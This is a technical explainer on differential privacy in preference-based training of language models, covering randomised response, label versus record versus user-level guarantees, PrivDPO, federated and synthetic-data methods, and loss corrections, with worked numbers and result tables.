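Under label privacy, neighbouring datasets differ in one preference label. Someone who knows the engineer's prompt and both answers still learns little about which answer the engineer marked. Label privacy suits paid annotators who rate public prompts, because only their opinions are secret. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) assume this situation in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*.

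Label privacy doesn't protect the engineer's prompt, which contains the diagnosis. A model could repeat the prompt word for word without breaking the guarantee. Using a curated dataset doesn't remove the problem. Cho and Sun note that prompts in Anthropic-HH can resemble real conversations about health, legal or financial matters.

Record privacy protects the prompt, both answers and the label together. Even an attacker who knows every other record in the dataset learns little about the remaining one. As with the engineer's ten conversations, the protection weakens when one person supplies many records.

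User-level privacy covers everything one person contributed, even if the attacker knows everyone else's data. But if the engineer's partner also asks the assistant about the illness, the engineer's guarantee doesn't cover that conversation, because it belongs to a different user. The developer also has to decide who counts as the user, because often one person writes the prompt and a contractor rates the answers. If ten contractors each rate one of the engineer's prompts, a guarantee of ε for each contractor's data gives the engineer a weaker guarantee of 10ε.

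### Why 50 small budgets make a large one

Suppose an annotator gives 50 labels, and each goes through randomised response at ε = 0.1. Each reported label is the true one 52.5% of the time. Changing one true label changes the probability of any reported label by a factor of at most $e^{0.1}$. Changing all 50 multiplies the factors:

$$\left(e^{0.1}\right)^{50} = e^{5} \approx 148.$$

The annotator's total budget is therefore 5, and an observer who starts out 50% sure of the annotator's politics could become 99.3% sure. That worst case requires all 50 noisy labels to point the same way, which almost never happens. If one political view determines all 50 true labels, an observer who guesses it from the majority of the noisy labels is right about 64% of the time. Tighter accounting that considers how rare the worst case is, with δ = 10⁻⁵, lowers the total to about 3.9.

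Real annotators contribute very different amounts of data. In *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) grouped 92,858 comparisons of Reddit summaries by annotator. Of the 53 annotators, one had made 12,985 comparisons and another had made just one. At ε = 0.1 per label, the busiest annotator's total ε is about 1,300, which gives no protection. Lowering that total to 5 would leave each reported label true only 50.01% of the time.

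That annotator also supplied 14% of the data, so a strong user-level guarantee would require the model to come out nearly the same without that data. A developer who wants user-level privacy should limit the number of labels per person and recruit more people before collection starts.

### Private training at the user level

With randomised response, a person's budget has to cover all of that person's labels, so each of $m$ labels gets only ε/m. Zhang and colleagues show that this makes extra labels harmful. For a linear reward model with $d$ features and $n$ people who each give many labels, they bound the error of randomised response and of their own method, AUP-RLHF, as follows, leaving out constants and logarithms:

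$$\text{randomised response: } \frac{d\sqrt{m}}{\varepsilon\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \text{AUP-RLHF: } \frac{d\sqrt{d}}{\varepsilon\, n\sqrt{m}}.$$

Going from 50 to 200 labels per person doubles the first bound and halves the second.

AUP-RLHF trains the reward model with a variant of DP-SGD. At each step it picks a random batch of people and averages each person's gradients over all their labels. These averages tend to lie close together, because averaging over more labels removes more of the random variation. The algorithm then runs a private test of whether most of the averages lie within a set distance of each other, and stops training if they don't. Otherwise, it drops anyone whose average is far from most of the others, averages the rest and adds noise in proportion to the set distance. That distance shrinks as $1/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of labels per person. In the usual alternative,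 user-wise DP-SGD, the noise depends on a fixed clipping threshold.

The summarisation experiment used 50 labels from each of 1,800 people. GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with those of the same model before preference training. At ε = 3, every private method won less than half of the comparisons, so a developer limited to that privacy budget would have done better to skip preference training. At ε = 8, AUP-RLHF's win rate on Gemma-2-2B rose from 39% to 63%, and it beat the other private methods.

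Its advantage depends on the budget. At ε = 8 with 50 labels per person, the effective noise was 0.19, compared with 0.75 for user-wise DP-SGD. At ε = 1 the two were almost equal, at 2.43 and 2.40. The researchers gave every person the same number of labels, which real annotators rarely have. They did not test how dropping outliers affects safety training, but it could be a problem because an annotator who specialises in a rare harm may look like an outlier.

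### Following one record through five places

Each person can add noise to their own data before sharing it, or a trusted party can add noise after collecting everyone's data. The second option is much more accurate. Suppose a developer wants to know how many of 1,000 people preferred the cautious answer, at ε = 1. A trusted party can add noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 to the true count. If each person randomises their own answer instead, the estimated count has a standard deviation of about 30.

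Where the noise is added also affects which unit of data it makes sense to protect. *On Theoretical Limits of Learning with Label Differential Privacy* (2025) compares how fast the best possible method's error falls as data accumulate. With local noise, the error falls much faster if only the labels need protection, because randomising a long list of features destroys most of the information in it. With central noise, it falls at the same rate whether the features are protected or not. These results concern classification and regression in general and leave out constant factors, but they suggest that a developer with a trusted data holder gains little by leaving prompts unprotected.

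**On the device.** *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) defines local label privacy as randomising each label before the learner receives it. The engineer's phone keeps the true choice and sends a noisy one, so neither a dishonest employee nor a hacker can find the true label in the company's records. But if the assistant runs on the company's servers, the company already has the prompt and both answers. Later training on the noisy label causes no further privacy loss. If the phone sends a label more than once, however, it must reuse the same noisy version, because the company could average out fresh noise. Adding noise to every label can also hide a signal present in only a few labels.

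To add noise to the stored labels, a trusted collector receives each true label, randomises it once and passes the noisy version to the training team. Jiang and colleagues use noisy labels of this kind in PrivDPO and leave user-level protection to future work. The collector can see the true label until someone deletes it. The training team can reuse the noisy labels as often as it likes. This approach does not protect the prompt.

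**DP-SGD adds noise to the language model's gradients.** The engineer's whole record stays readable inside the training system, and the privacy guarantee applies to the finished model. The guarantee can cover the prompt as well as the label. Each additional model trained on the record adds to the total privacy loss.

Cho and Sun's private reward learning adds the noise in the reward model. It also protects the whole record, though the record stays readable while the reward model trains. Using the finished reward model is post-processing and causes no further privacy loss, as long as the engineer's prompt isn't reused as a prompt for reinforcement learning or as an example for supervised fine-tuning. If it were, the language model could memorise it directly.

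Noise can be added while generating synthetic preference data. A trusted party uses the real records once to produce artificial comparisons and gives only those to the training team. The real records stay readable during that step, and the developer can delete them afterwards. Later training on the artificial comparisons uses no additional privacy budget, whatever the method.

### Federated preference learning

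In federated preference learning, the comparisons stay on the devices where people made them. In Wu and colleagues' method, FedBis, the engineer's phone trains a selector, a model that predicts which of two answers the engineer would choose. The phone sends the selector to a server, which averages it with selectors from other clients. After 500 rounds of training and averaging, the server uses the shared selector to label pairs of answers to its own prompts, then trains the language model on the labeled pairs with DPO. An automated judge preferred the resulting LLaMA-2-7B summaries to human-written ones in 92% of cases, compared with 77% for the original model.

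A variant called FedBiscuit trains several selectors for groups of clients with similar preferences. To form the groups, the server collects each client's loss on every selector.

In *FedRLHF* (Fan, Tan and colleagues, 2024), each client runs reinforcement learning on its own feedback and sends the change in the model's parameters. With ten clients and simulated feedback, accuracy at predicting film ratings rose from 63% to 78% in five rounds. *PluralLLM* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) treats each group of survey respondents as a client, and each group sends the parameters of a model that predicts its opinions. Training converged after 634 rounds, compared with 1,180 passes through the data for centralised training, but each round included six local passes, so the lower count did not mean less computation. The alignment score for unseen groups was about 4% better than with centralised training.

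Several 2026 systems adapt to clients who disagree. In *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026) add a short numerical summary of each client's preferences to the model updates. On Anthropic-HH with 100 clients and Gemma-2B, their method won 60% of helpfulness comparisons and 92% of harmlessness comparisons against a fixed baseline, compared with 43% and 76% for FedBiscuit. But the server forwards the summaries to other clients, and the summaries clearly separate clients who value helpfulness from those who value harmlessness. Anyone who receives a summary may therefore be able to tell which kind of client it describes.

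In *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters*, Jiang and Sarkar (2026) keep a small personal part of the model on each client and average the rest through the server. Their training reached a lower gradient norm than ordinary federated DPO, with competitive loss and reward accuracy.

*Replacing Parameters with Preferences* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps each client's whole reward model on the client. The server receives individual reward scores, along with updates to a small network that selects which client to ask. In the paper's tests, a membership attack on the scores did no better than guessing, and an attempt to reconstruct images from the updates failed. These results are encouraging, but they cover only two attacks and don't limit what a better attack could reveal.

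FedBiscuit, FedRLHF, PluralLLM, and the systems by Koo and colleagues and by Lu and colleagues add no differential privacy. Fan and colleagues mention it as a possible future addition.

Keeping data on a device doesn't by itself guarantee privacy, because the updates sent to the server depend on the data. Suppose a client has a single comparison, as one of the 53 annotators did, and sends one gradient of the DPO loss. Swapping the label reverses the gradient's direction. A server that knows the prompt and both answers can calculate the two possible directions and learn the label from the one the client sent.

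Wu and colleagues suggest secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique that shows the server only the combined update. It adds no noise, so the combined update can still leak information about the clients, especially when there are only five, as in the summarisation test. It also wouldn't hide the separate losses that FedBiscuit needs for grouping, but developers may not need those losses. Kim (2026), in *Global Federated Learning strategies for building efficient personalized models*, found that after enough local fine-tuning, one shared reward model gave better personal models than several grouped ones.

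Adding enough noise to these systems would be difficult. With five clients per round and a noise multiplier of 1, the noise-batch ratio is 0.2, about 13 times the highest value in McKenna and colleagues' experiments. *Vision Paper* (2026) warns that noise can swamp the DPO signal early in training, when the model barely distinguishes the preferred answer from the rejected one. It conjectures, though this is still unproved, that the number of comparisons each client needs grows as 1/ε², so halving ε would require four times as many.

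### Private synthetic preference data

*Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* presents DPPrefSyn, a method that protects whole records. A public embedding model converts the engineer's prompt and the preferred answer into a list of about 1,000 numbers, then does the same for the prompt and the rejected answer. Subtracting one list from the other gives a rough description of what the engineer preferred, such as caution.

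Two private steps then compress each difference to 20 numbers and sort the differences into five clusters. Each step uses its own share of the privacy budget. The rest of the budget goes to DP-SGD, which trains a simple linear reward model for each cluster. Each record belongs to only one cluster, so the privacy losses from training the five models don't accumulate.

A language model then writes five answers to each public prompt. The method picks a cluster at random, with larger clusters more likely, and scores the answers with that cluster's reward model. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers become the preferred and rejected answers in a new comparison, unless their scores are too close. The cluster sizes must come from the private clustering step, because exact counts would release extra information.

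The table shows how often GPT-4o chose a Pythia-2.8B model's answers over the preferred answers in the test data. The model went through supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, on either real or synthetic comparisons.

| Dataset | Training data | ε = 0.5 | ε = 2 | ε = 8 | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | Real | 35.0% | 37.0% | 36.9% | 38.7% |
| Anthropic-HH | Synthetic | 55.1% | 56.5% | 56.9% | 57.5% |
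| OpenAssistant | Real | 5.7% | 6.2% | 6.3% | 8.2% |
| OpenAssistant | Synthetic | 9.9% | 11.0% | 12.1% | 12.4% |
| TL;DR summaries | Real | 59.7% | 62.0% | 63.1% | 64.5% |
| TL;DR summaries | Synthetic | 67.5% | 68.5% | 71.0% | 72.2% |

The synthetic data perform better even without noise, so better privacy accounting can't be the main reason for their advantage. Much of the gain seems to come from the chat model that writes the answers. On Anthropic-HH at ε = 0.5, supervised fine-tuning on the synthetic answers already reaches 54.9%, and DPO adds only 0.2 points. The paper reports that DPPrefSyn still performs better when both approaches share the same prompts or the same answer generator.

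The choice of generator can nevertheless matter far more than ε. In a test on OpenAssistant with Llama-3-8B at ε = 4, the win rate was 60% when a Qwen model wrote the answers and 42% when a Llama model did. Private training on real data reached 46%. Removing the noise changed each synthetic result by less than two points. A flat privacy–utility curve may therefore show only that the generator is good, so a developer should also test the same generator without private data and compare the results.

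The experiments also set δ to 1/n, far above the recommended level, which weakens the stated guarantee. Membership attacks on the synthetic data did little better than guessing even without noise, so their failure is weak evidence about the effect of ε. For safety training, the synthetic comparisons won't cover a rare kind of harm if none of the public prompts raises it, even if the private records did.

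### Matching the unit to the place

If the prompts are public and annotators don't trust the collector, randomising labels on the device is the natural choice. If the prompts come from real users, the developer needs at least record privacy, which requires a party trusted with the true records. If the developer also expects to train several models, a private reward model or synthetic data makes sense. When some people contribute many records, the developer should set ε per user and cap each person's contribution.

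In the table, $m$ is the number of labels per person. "None" means either that noise added in that place cannot protect that unit or that no method described above does so. The record-level methods also protect the label.

| Where the noise goes | Label | Record | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the device | Randomised response | None | Randomised response at ε/m per label (labels only) |
| Stored labels | PrivDPO | None | Randomised response at ε/m per label (labels only) |
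| Language model's gradients | None | DP-SGD with DPO | User-wise DP-SGD |
| Reward model | None | Private reward learning | AUP-RLHF (labels only) |
| Synthetic preference data | None | DPPrefSyn | None |

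## Adding noise to preference labels

Randomised response hides annotators' choices by flipping some labels at random. It began in 1965 as a survey technique for sensitive questions. A preference label has only two possible values, so simple arithmetic gives the share of labels flipped at each ε and the number of extra labels needed to compensate. Training on the noisy labels is harder, because ordinary DPO learns distorted scores from them unless the developer corrects the loss.

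### From ε to a flip rate

Suppose the engineer marks the cautious answer about the dopamine agonist as better. The engineer's phone reports this choice with probability $p$ and the opposite choice with probability $q = 1 - p$. A report of "cautious" then has probability $p$ if the engineer chose the cautious answer and $q$ if the engineer chose the informative one. Differential privacy requires $p/q$ to be at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. The least noisy rule makes the two equal, which gives

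$$p = \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}, \qquad q = \frac{1}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}.$$

At ε = 1, the phone reports the true choice 73.1% of the time and flips it 26.9% of the time.

If a share μ of people truly prefer the cautious answer, the expected share of reports in its favour is

$$r = p\mu + q(1-\mu) = q + J\mu, \qquad J = p - q = \frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1} = \tanh(\varepsilon/2).$$

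J is the Youden index, the share of the signal that survives the flips. If 620 of 1,000 people prefer the cautious answer, about 555 reports favour it at ε = 1. Its lead shrinks from 24 percentage points to 11, because J is 0.462 at this ε. The flip rate can be public, so the developer can correct for the shrinkage by estimating μ as $(r-q)/J$. This estimate is right on average, but dividing by J magnifies its random error.

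### How many extra labels the noise requires

One true label has variance μ(1 − μ). One reported label has variance $r(1-r)$, which works out to $J^2\mu(1-\mu) + pq$. Dividing by $J^2$ gives the variance after the correction, and comparing that with the variance of a true label gives the label multiplier, the number of noisy labels that are as informative as one true label:

$$1 + \frac{pq}{J^2\,\mu(1-\mu)} = 1 + \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{(e^{\varepsilon}-1)^2}\cdot\frac{1}{\mu(1-\mu)}.$$

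The multiplier is smallest when people split evenly. There μ(1 − μ) is 1/4 and the formula reduces to $1/J^2$.

| ε | Flip rate | J | Multiplier, even split (1/J²) | Multiplier, 90% agree | Multiplier, 99% agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 0.245 | 16.7 | 44.5 | 397 |
| 1 | 26.9% | 0.462 | 4.7 | 11.2 | 94 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 0.762 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 19 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.964 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.9 |

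At ε = 1, 10,000 noisy labels on evenly split comparisons give about the same precision as 2,100 true ones. The multiplier $1/J^2$ is a best case, and a developer who plans with it will collect too few labels when people mostly agree. True labels from a nearly unanimous group hardly vary, so the added flips cause almost all of the random error. The multipliers also apply to estimating a score gap under the Bradley–Terry model. A gap of 2 corresponds to 88% agreement, and estimating it at ε = 1 takes 9.8 times as many labels as it would without noise.

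The last column applies to estimating the exact level of agreement. Often it is enough to know which answer most people prefer, which takes far fewer labels. With 99% agreement, a single true label matches the majority's choice 99% of the time, and at ε = 1 a majority vote of 23 noisy labels is about as reliable.

### Why flipped labels bias DPO

DPO fits the model's score gaps to the labels in the dataset. Flipping changes the share of labels in favour of the cautious answer from μ to $q + J\mu$, so the best-fitting gap changes from the log-odds of μ to the log-odds of $q + J\mu$. At ε = 1, a true gap of 0.2 becomes 0.09, a gap of 2 becomes 0.74, and a gap of 5 becomes 0.98. Small gaps are multiplied by about J. Large gaps cannot exceed ε after flipping, because the reported share cannot exceed $p$, and the log-odds of $p$ are ε.

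More data doesn't remove this bias. A model trained on unlimited labels at ε = 1 would still give a mildly bad answer and a dangerous one similar scores, because both gaps would be just below 1. Flipping preserves the order of the two answers in a pair, since $q + J\mu$ is above one half whenever μ is. Plain flipping can therefore produce a model that ranks most pairs correctly but stays much too close to the reference model.

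With a finite dataset, how accurately a model trained on noisy labels ranks responses depends on how distinct the preferences are. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analysed DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, without any correction for flips. They modelled the internal representations of the training examples as two clusters on a sphere, with opposite preferences in each. If the clusters are far enough apart, the trained model ranks almost all new pairs correctly at any flip rate below one half minus a term proportional to $\sqrt{\log N / N}$, where $N$ is the number of records. Since $q$ is $(1-J)/2$, this means $J^2N$ must exceed a constant multiple of $\log N$. Less concentrated clusters need many more records for the same accuracy. The analysis covers only short training runs, in which the loss stays within a constant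 factor of its starting value. In experiments with Llama-3.1-8B on Anthropic's persona datasets, which are collections of statements that express particular traits or views, accuracy also fell faster for some kinds of preference than for others as the flip rate rose.

Im and Li also cite reports that more than 25% of the labels in Anthropic-HH are noisy even without privacy noise. If those errors were independent flips at a rate of 25%, half of the signal would remain. Flipping the labels again for privacy at ε = 1 would leave 0.5 × 0.462, or 23%, of the signal, as much as flipping them once at a rate of 38%. The existing errors don't lower the formal ε, because nobody knows how likely a particular annotator was to make one.

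### Correcting the loss

The developer knows the flip rate exactly and can use it to remove the bias. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, replace the DPO loss with a weighted difference of two losses. Write $\ell$ for the DPO loss if the reported label is correct and $\ell'$ for the loss if the opposite label is correct. The corrected loss is

$$\hat L = \frac{p\,\ell - q\,\ell'}{p - q}.$$

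To see that this works, suppose the engineer truly prefers the cautious answer, and let $\ell$ now be the loss on that true label. With probability $p$ the label is not flipped and contributes $(p\ell - q\ell')/J$. With probability $q$ it is flipped, which swaps the two losses, and it contributes $(p\ell' - q\ell)/J$. The $\ell'$ terms cancel in the average, leaving $(p^2 - q^2)\,\ell/J$, which equals $\ell$ because $p + q = 1$.

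The corrected loss for a single record can be far from the true loss. If the model already scores the cautious answer 2 points higher, the true loss is 0.13. At ε = 1, the corrected loss is −1.04 for an unflipped label and 3.29 for a flipped one, and its average over random flips is 0.13. The variance of the corrected loss is $e^{\varepsilon}/(e^{\varepsilon}-1)^2$ times the square of the score gap, so the standard deviation here is 1.9, about 15 times the true loss. A developer needs enough records for these errors to average out. Under the simplifying assumption that scores depend linearly on known features, Chowdhury and colleagues show that the corrected method needs roughly $1/J^2$ times as many records as ordinary DPO needs with clean labels.

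The researchers tested the correction on film reviews with 40% of the labels flipped, equivalent to ε = 0.41. They trained GPT-2-large on 10,000 comparisons to continue reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true rewards. After 1,000 steps, DPO averaged a reward of 0.99 with clean labels, 0.88 with flipped labels, and 0.99 with flipped labels and the corrected loss. When they instead trained a reward model and then used PPO, the correction raised the reward from 0.78 to 0.94, compared with 0.99 for clean labels. Conservative DPO, a common remedy that adds the two losses in proportions $p$ and $q$ instead of subtracting one from the other, scored only 0.83 and leaves a bias of its own. The task was easy, because positive tone is a simple target and the researchers discarded pairs whose rewards were close.

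Another correction changes the model's prediction but keeps the form of the loss. The developer computes the probability of the *reported* label, $q + J\sigma(\text{gap})$, and minimises its negative logarithm. The score gap inside the formula can then take its true value even though the reported share never exceeds $p$. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2024), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, could guarantee the accuracy of this likelihood method only when ε was larger than the largest possible score gap. With gaps of up to 4, for example, the guarantee would not cover any ε below 4. They designed an unbiased loss to avoid this restriction. Weng, He and Zhou (2025), in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*, later proved that the likelihood method is close to the best possible at every ε.

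The two corrections give very different weights to a record that contradicts the model. Suppose that at ε = 1 the model scores the reportedly worse answer 4 points higher. Ordinary DPO, whose maximum weight is 1, gives this record's gradient a weight of 0.98. The unbiased loss raises the weight to 1.56. The likelihood method lowers it to 0.03, because such a strong contradiction is far more likely to be a flip than a true choice. The low weight makes training stable but slows learning where the model starts out confidently wrong, which is a risk with rare harms.

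The unbiased loss has the opposite weakness, because a flexible model that sees the same records many times can keep lowering the loss by memorising flipped labels. At ε = 1, the loss's weight never drops below 0.58, even for records the model already ranks as reported. Developers using this loss should monitor the corrected loss on held-out records and stop training when it begins to rise.

### How PrivDPO works

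PrivDPO, which Jiang and colleagues published in August 2026, adds the noise during training. It relies on the fact that the secret choice affects only one number in the DPO gradient, and that number has only two possible values. For the engineer's record, the gradient is $-\beta\psi v$. The vector $v$ is the direction in parameter space that makes the cautious answer more likely and the informative one less likely, and it depends only on the text and the current model. The number ψ, which lies between 0 and 1, is the current model's probability that the rejected answer is better. If the engineer had chosen the informative answer, ψ − 1 would replace ψ and the rest of the gradient would be the same.

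PrivDPO replaces this number with a random one:

$$\tilde\psi = \begin{cases} \psi + \dfrac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1} & \text{with probability } p,\\[2ex] \psi - 1 - \dfrac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1} & \text{with probability } q. \end{cases}$$

At the start of training, the model is identical to the reference model, so ψ is 0.5 for every record. At ε = 1, the fraction is 0.58. If the engineer chose the cautious answer, PrivDPO uses +1.08 with probability 73.1% and −1.08 with probability 26.9%. The mean is 1.08 × 0.462 = 0.5, the correct value. If the engineer chose the informative answer, the two probabilities are swapped. Seeing +1.08 therefore multiplies an observer's odds that the engineer chose the cautious answer by 2.72, the most that ε = 1 allows.

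The training code multiplies the record's loss by $\tilde\psi/\psi$, here +2.16 or −2.16, and treats that weight as a constant, so it doesn't need to edit any gradients. Because the rest of training is unchanged, the method adds little computation, even for large models whose parameters are spread over several processors.

This is the same gradient that the corrected loss gives on randomly flipped labels. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proved that their correction adds $q/(1-2q)$ to the weight of every reported record, and at the flip rate for ε this fraction equals $1/(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$. When the engineer's label arrives unflipped, the corrected gradient has the coefficient $\psi + 1/(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$ along $v$. When it arrives flipped, the ordinary weight is 1 − ψ and the direction is −v, so the coefficient is

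$$-\left(1 - \psi + \frac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\right) = \psi - 1 - \frac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}.$$

Both values and both probabilities are the same as in PrivDPO. The algebra shows that a corrected loss on the flipped labels is enough to remove the bias, although Jiang and colleagues write that removing it takes more than simple post-processing of those labels.

For a single pass through the data, both methods produce the same distribution of trained models. Over several passes they differ, because PrivDPO draws new noise every time it reads a record and the privacy losses add up, so three passes at ε = 1 give a total ε of 3. Weng and colleagues point out that a label flipped once can be reused for any number of passes without further privacy loss.

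If PrivDPO kept its total ε at 1 over three passes, each pass would have ε = 1/3. After averaging the three draws, the coefficient would have a variance of 2.97, compared with 0.92 for a label flipped once at ε = 1. Flipping labels in advance also means the training system never has to hold the true labels, which PrivDPO as published must read during training.

### What PrivDPO's experiments show

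Jiang and colleagues used one pass through the data, a batch size of 64 and the same learning rate for every method. Their main baseline flipped labels without correcting the loss. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct at ε = 1. Reward accuracy is the share of test pairs in which training raised the preferred answer's probability by a larger factor than the rejected one's. Reward margin is the average gap between the two answers' DPO scores.

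| Dataset | Measure | Plain flipping | PrivDPO | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | Reward accuracy | 60.3% | 63.6% | 64.8% |
| Anthropic-HH | Reward margin | 0.109 | 0.316 | 0.393 |
| TL;DR summaries | Reward accuracy | 66.2% | 67.1% | 67.5% |
| TL;DR summaries | Reward margin | 0.154 | 0.396 | 0.497 |
| UltraFeedback | Reward accuracy | 70.4% | 70.8% | 71.8% |
| UltraFeedback | Reward margin | 0.218 | 0.538 | 0.684 |

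Plain flipping keeps most of the accuracy but loses about 70% of the margin, as expected from the bias. PrivDPO recovers most of the margin. PrivDPO is equivalent to flipping with a corrected loss, so the comparison measures the value of the correction. It gives no reason to prefer PrivDPO to corrected flipping, which the researchers did not test.

PrivDPO had higher reward accuracy on all three datasets than two unbiased alternatives, which apply general-purpose methods for adding noise to numbers. These methods add more noise than necessary because they protect a number that could lie anywhere between −1 and 1, while ψ has only two possible values for a given record. With ψ = 0.5 and ε = 1, one of them, Duchi's mechanism, gives a variance of 4.43, compared with 0.92 for PrivDPO.

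The results come from one random seed. Preliminary runs with other seeds had standard deviations of about one percentage point in accuracy and less than 5% in margin. The 3.3-point lead on Anthropic-HH is probably real, but the accuracy differences on the other two datasets could be chance. The lead on Anthropic-HH at ε = 0.5, where PrivDPO reached 59.4% and plain flipping 58.6%, could also be chance. But the margins at that budget were 0.154 for PrivDPO and 0.040 for plain flipping, and GPT-4.1 preferred the PrivDPO model's answers in 70% of comparisons between the two. A developer who looked only at reward accuracy would have missed that difference. Against ordinary DPO, PrivDPO won 49% of comparisons when the model was Qwen and 40% when it was Pythia-2.8B, so the loss from privacy depends on the model.

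Larger models from the same family benefited more from the correction at ε = 0.5.

| Model size | Plain flipping | PrivDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 58.6% | 59.4% |
| 7 billion | 58.9% | 63.2% |
| 14 billion | 59.1% | 65.6% |
| 32 billion | 55.5% | 65.2% |

The paper does not report reward accuracy without privacy noise for the three larger models, so the table shows the benefit of the correction but not how much the noise lowers accuracy at those sizes.

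Jiang and colleagues also trained the 3-billion-parameter model on Anthropic-HH with DP-SGD at ε = 16. Reward accuracy was 55% and the margin was 0.01, both far below PrivDPO's results at ε = 1. Changing the clipping threshold from 0.1 to 100 made no clear difference, and training took six times as long as ordinary DPO. This is weak evidence that DP-SGD cannot work for preferences, because DP-SGD protects the prompt and answers as well as the label, and a batch of 64 is small for private training. *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (2026) also found that simple noise on labels beat noise on gradients.

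The researchers did not tune the settings separately at each ε, so none of these figures is a point on a true privacy–utility curve. Better settings might narrow or widen the gaps between methods.

### How the error falls as labels accumulate

Theory helps with a question that experiments on a few datasets can't settle, namely whether collecting more labels eventually makes the privacy noise unimportant. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan studied a reward model that is linear in $d$ known features. Without privacy, the error in its parameters falls in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $n$ is the number of labels. They derived the extra error that label privacy adds, leaving out constants:

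$$\text{local noise: } \frac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}, \qquad \text{central noise: } \frac{\text{a power of } d}{\varepsilon\, n}.$$

With local noise, the extra error falls at the same rate as the ordinary sampling error. Going from 10,000 labels to a million divides both by 10, so the noise never becomes negligible, and the developer always needs the same multiple of the labels that would be enough without noise. With central noise, the same increase divides the extra error by 100 and the sampling error by 10, so the extra error hardly matters in a large enough dataset. Lower bounds have been proved for both cases, so no method that uses local noise can avoid the $1/(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$ factor.

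The omitted constants grow quickly with the largest score gap, because the upper bound divides by the slope of the sigmoid at that gap. The slope is 0.25 at a gap of 0 and 0.018 at a gap of 4, so near-unanimous preferences are hard to measure precisely in this analysis too.

An accurate reward model is only a step towards a good language model. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* bounds the shortfall of the final model, meaning how far its RLHF objective, with the KL penalty included, lies below the best achievable value. With randomised response the shortfall is of order

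$$\frac{1}{(e^{\varepsilon}-1)^2\, n},$$

and a matching lower bound shows that no method of local label privacy can improve on this rate. Earlier work that measured the reward without the KL penalty had obtained $1/\big((e^{\varepsilon}-1)\sqrt{n}\big)$. The newer rate looks much better, since doubling the labels halves the shortfall instead of reducing it by 29%. But the objectives differ, and the exchange between privacy and data is the same for both. For small ε, halving ε requires about four times as many labels to keep the shortfall where it was.

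*Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* describes this tradeoff as a reduction in effective sample size from $n$ labels to $J^2n$. This description is consistent with the paper's experiment, which trained Llama-3.2-1B on 38,821 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data.

| Method | Effective labels, J²n | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | none | 53.8% |
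| Private RLHF, ε = 0.1 | 97 | 53.0% |
| Private RLHF, ε = 0.5 | 2,300 | 55.4% |
| Private RLHF, ε = 2 | 22,500 | 60.7% |
| DPO without privacy | 38,821 | 70.4% |

At ε = 0.1 the dataset holds about as much information as 97 true labels, and the model is no better than it was before preference training. The ten-point gap between the last two rows probably has another cause besides the flipped labels, since the private run at ε = 2 had more than half of the effective labels. The private runs used a reward model and PPO, and no run used that method without noise, so the experiment can't separate the effect of privacy from the effect of the algorithm.

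These rates also assume that the comparisons cover the kinds of answer the best model would give. The bound grows as those answers become rarer in the data, and if they never appear, extra labels on other answers don't help. Collecting new comparisons on the model's own answers during training can remove this dependence. The same paper proves that the total shortfall over $T$ rounds of this training then grows only as $\log T/(e^{\varepsilon}-1)^2$ when ε is small, but the algorithm behind this result needs too much computation to run in practice.

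### When some labels are also corrupted

Labels can be wrong for reasons unrelated to privacy. An annotator may click carelessly, a group of users may vote dishonestly, or an attacker may alter the database. In *Square$\chi$PO*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked whether such corruption does more harm when it happens before the labels are flipped for privacy or after. In their model, a share α of the labels comes from an arbitrary bad source, and nobody knows which ones.

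They found that corruption does more harm when it comes after flipping. Take the 1,000 people of whom 62% prefer the cautious answer, and suppose 5% of the labels, chosen at random, always favour the informative answer. If the corruption comes first, the share of labels for the cautious answer falls from 62% to 58.9%, and correcting for the flips at ε = 1 also gives 58.9% on average. If it comes after the flips, the share of reports for the cautious answer falls from 55.5% to 52.8%. The correction divides by J, which magnifies this drop and gives an estimate of 56.0%, almost twice as far from 62% as when the corruption comes first.

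Zhou and colleagues bounded the damage by $\sqrt{\alpha}$ for corruption before flipping and by $\sqrt{\alpha/J}$ for corruption afterwards. Weng and colleagues tightened these bounds to α and α/J. With α at 5% and ε at 0.5, the new terms are 0.05 and 0.20, before multiplying by constants that depend on how well the data cover good answers. Neither term shrinks as the number of labels grows, because collecting more data averages out random flips but not corruption that consistently pushes in one direction.

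The DPO loss has no upper limit, so a single bad label that contradicts a confident model can add a very large loss. Zhou and colleagues instead use a squared error on probabilities. They code the reported label as +1 or −1, divide it by J to undo the shrinkage, and compare it with $2\sigma(\text{gap}) - 1$. This caps each record's loss for a given ε, and the method doesn't require knowing whether the corruption came before or after the flips.

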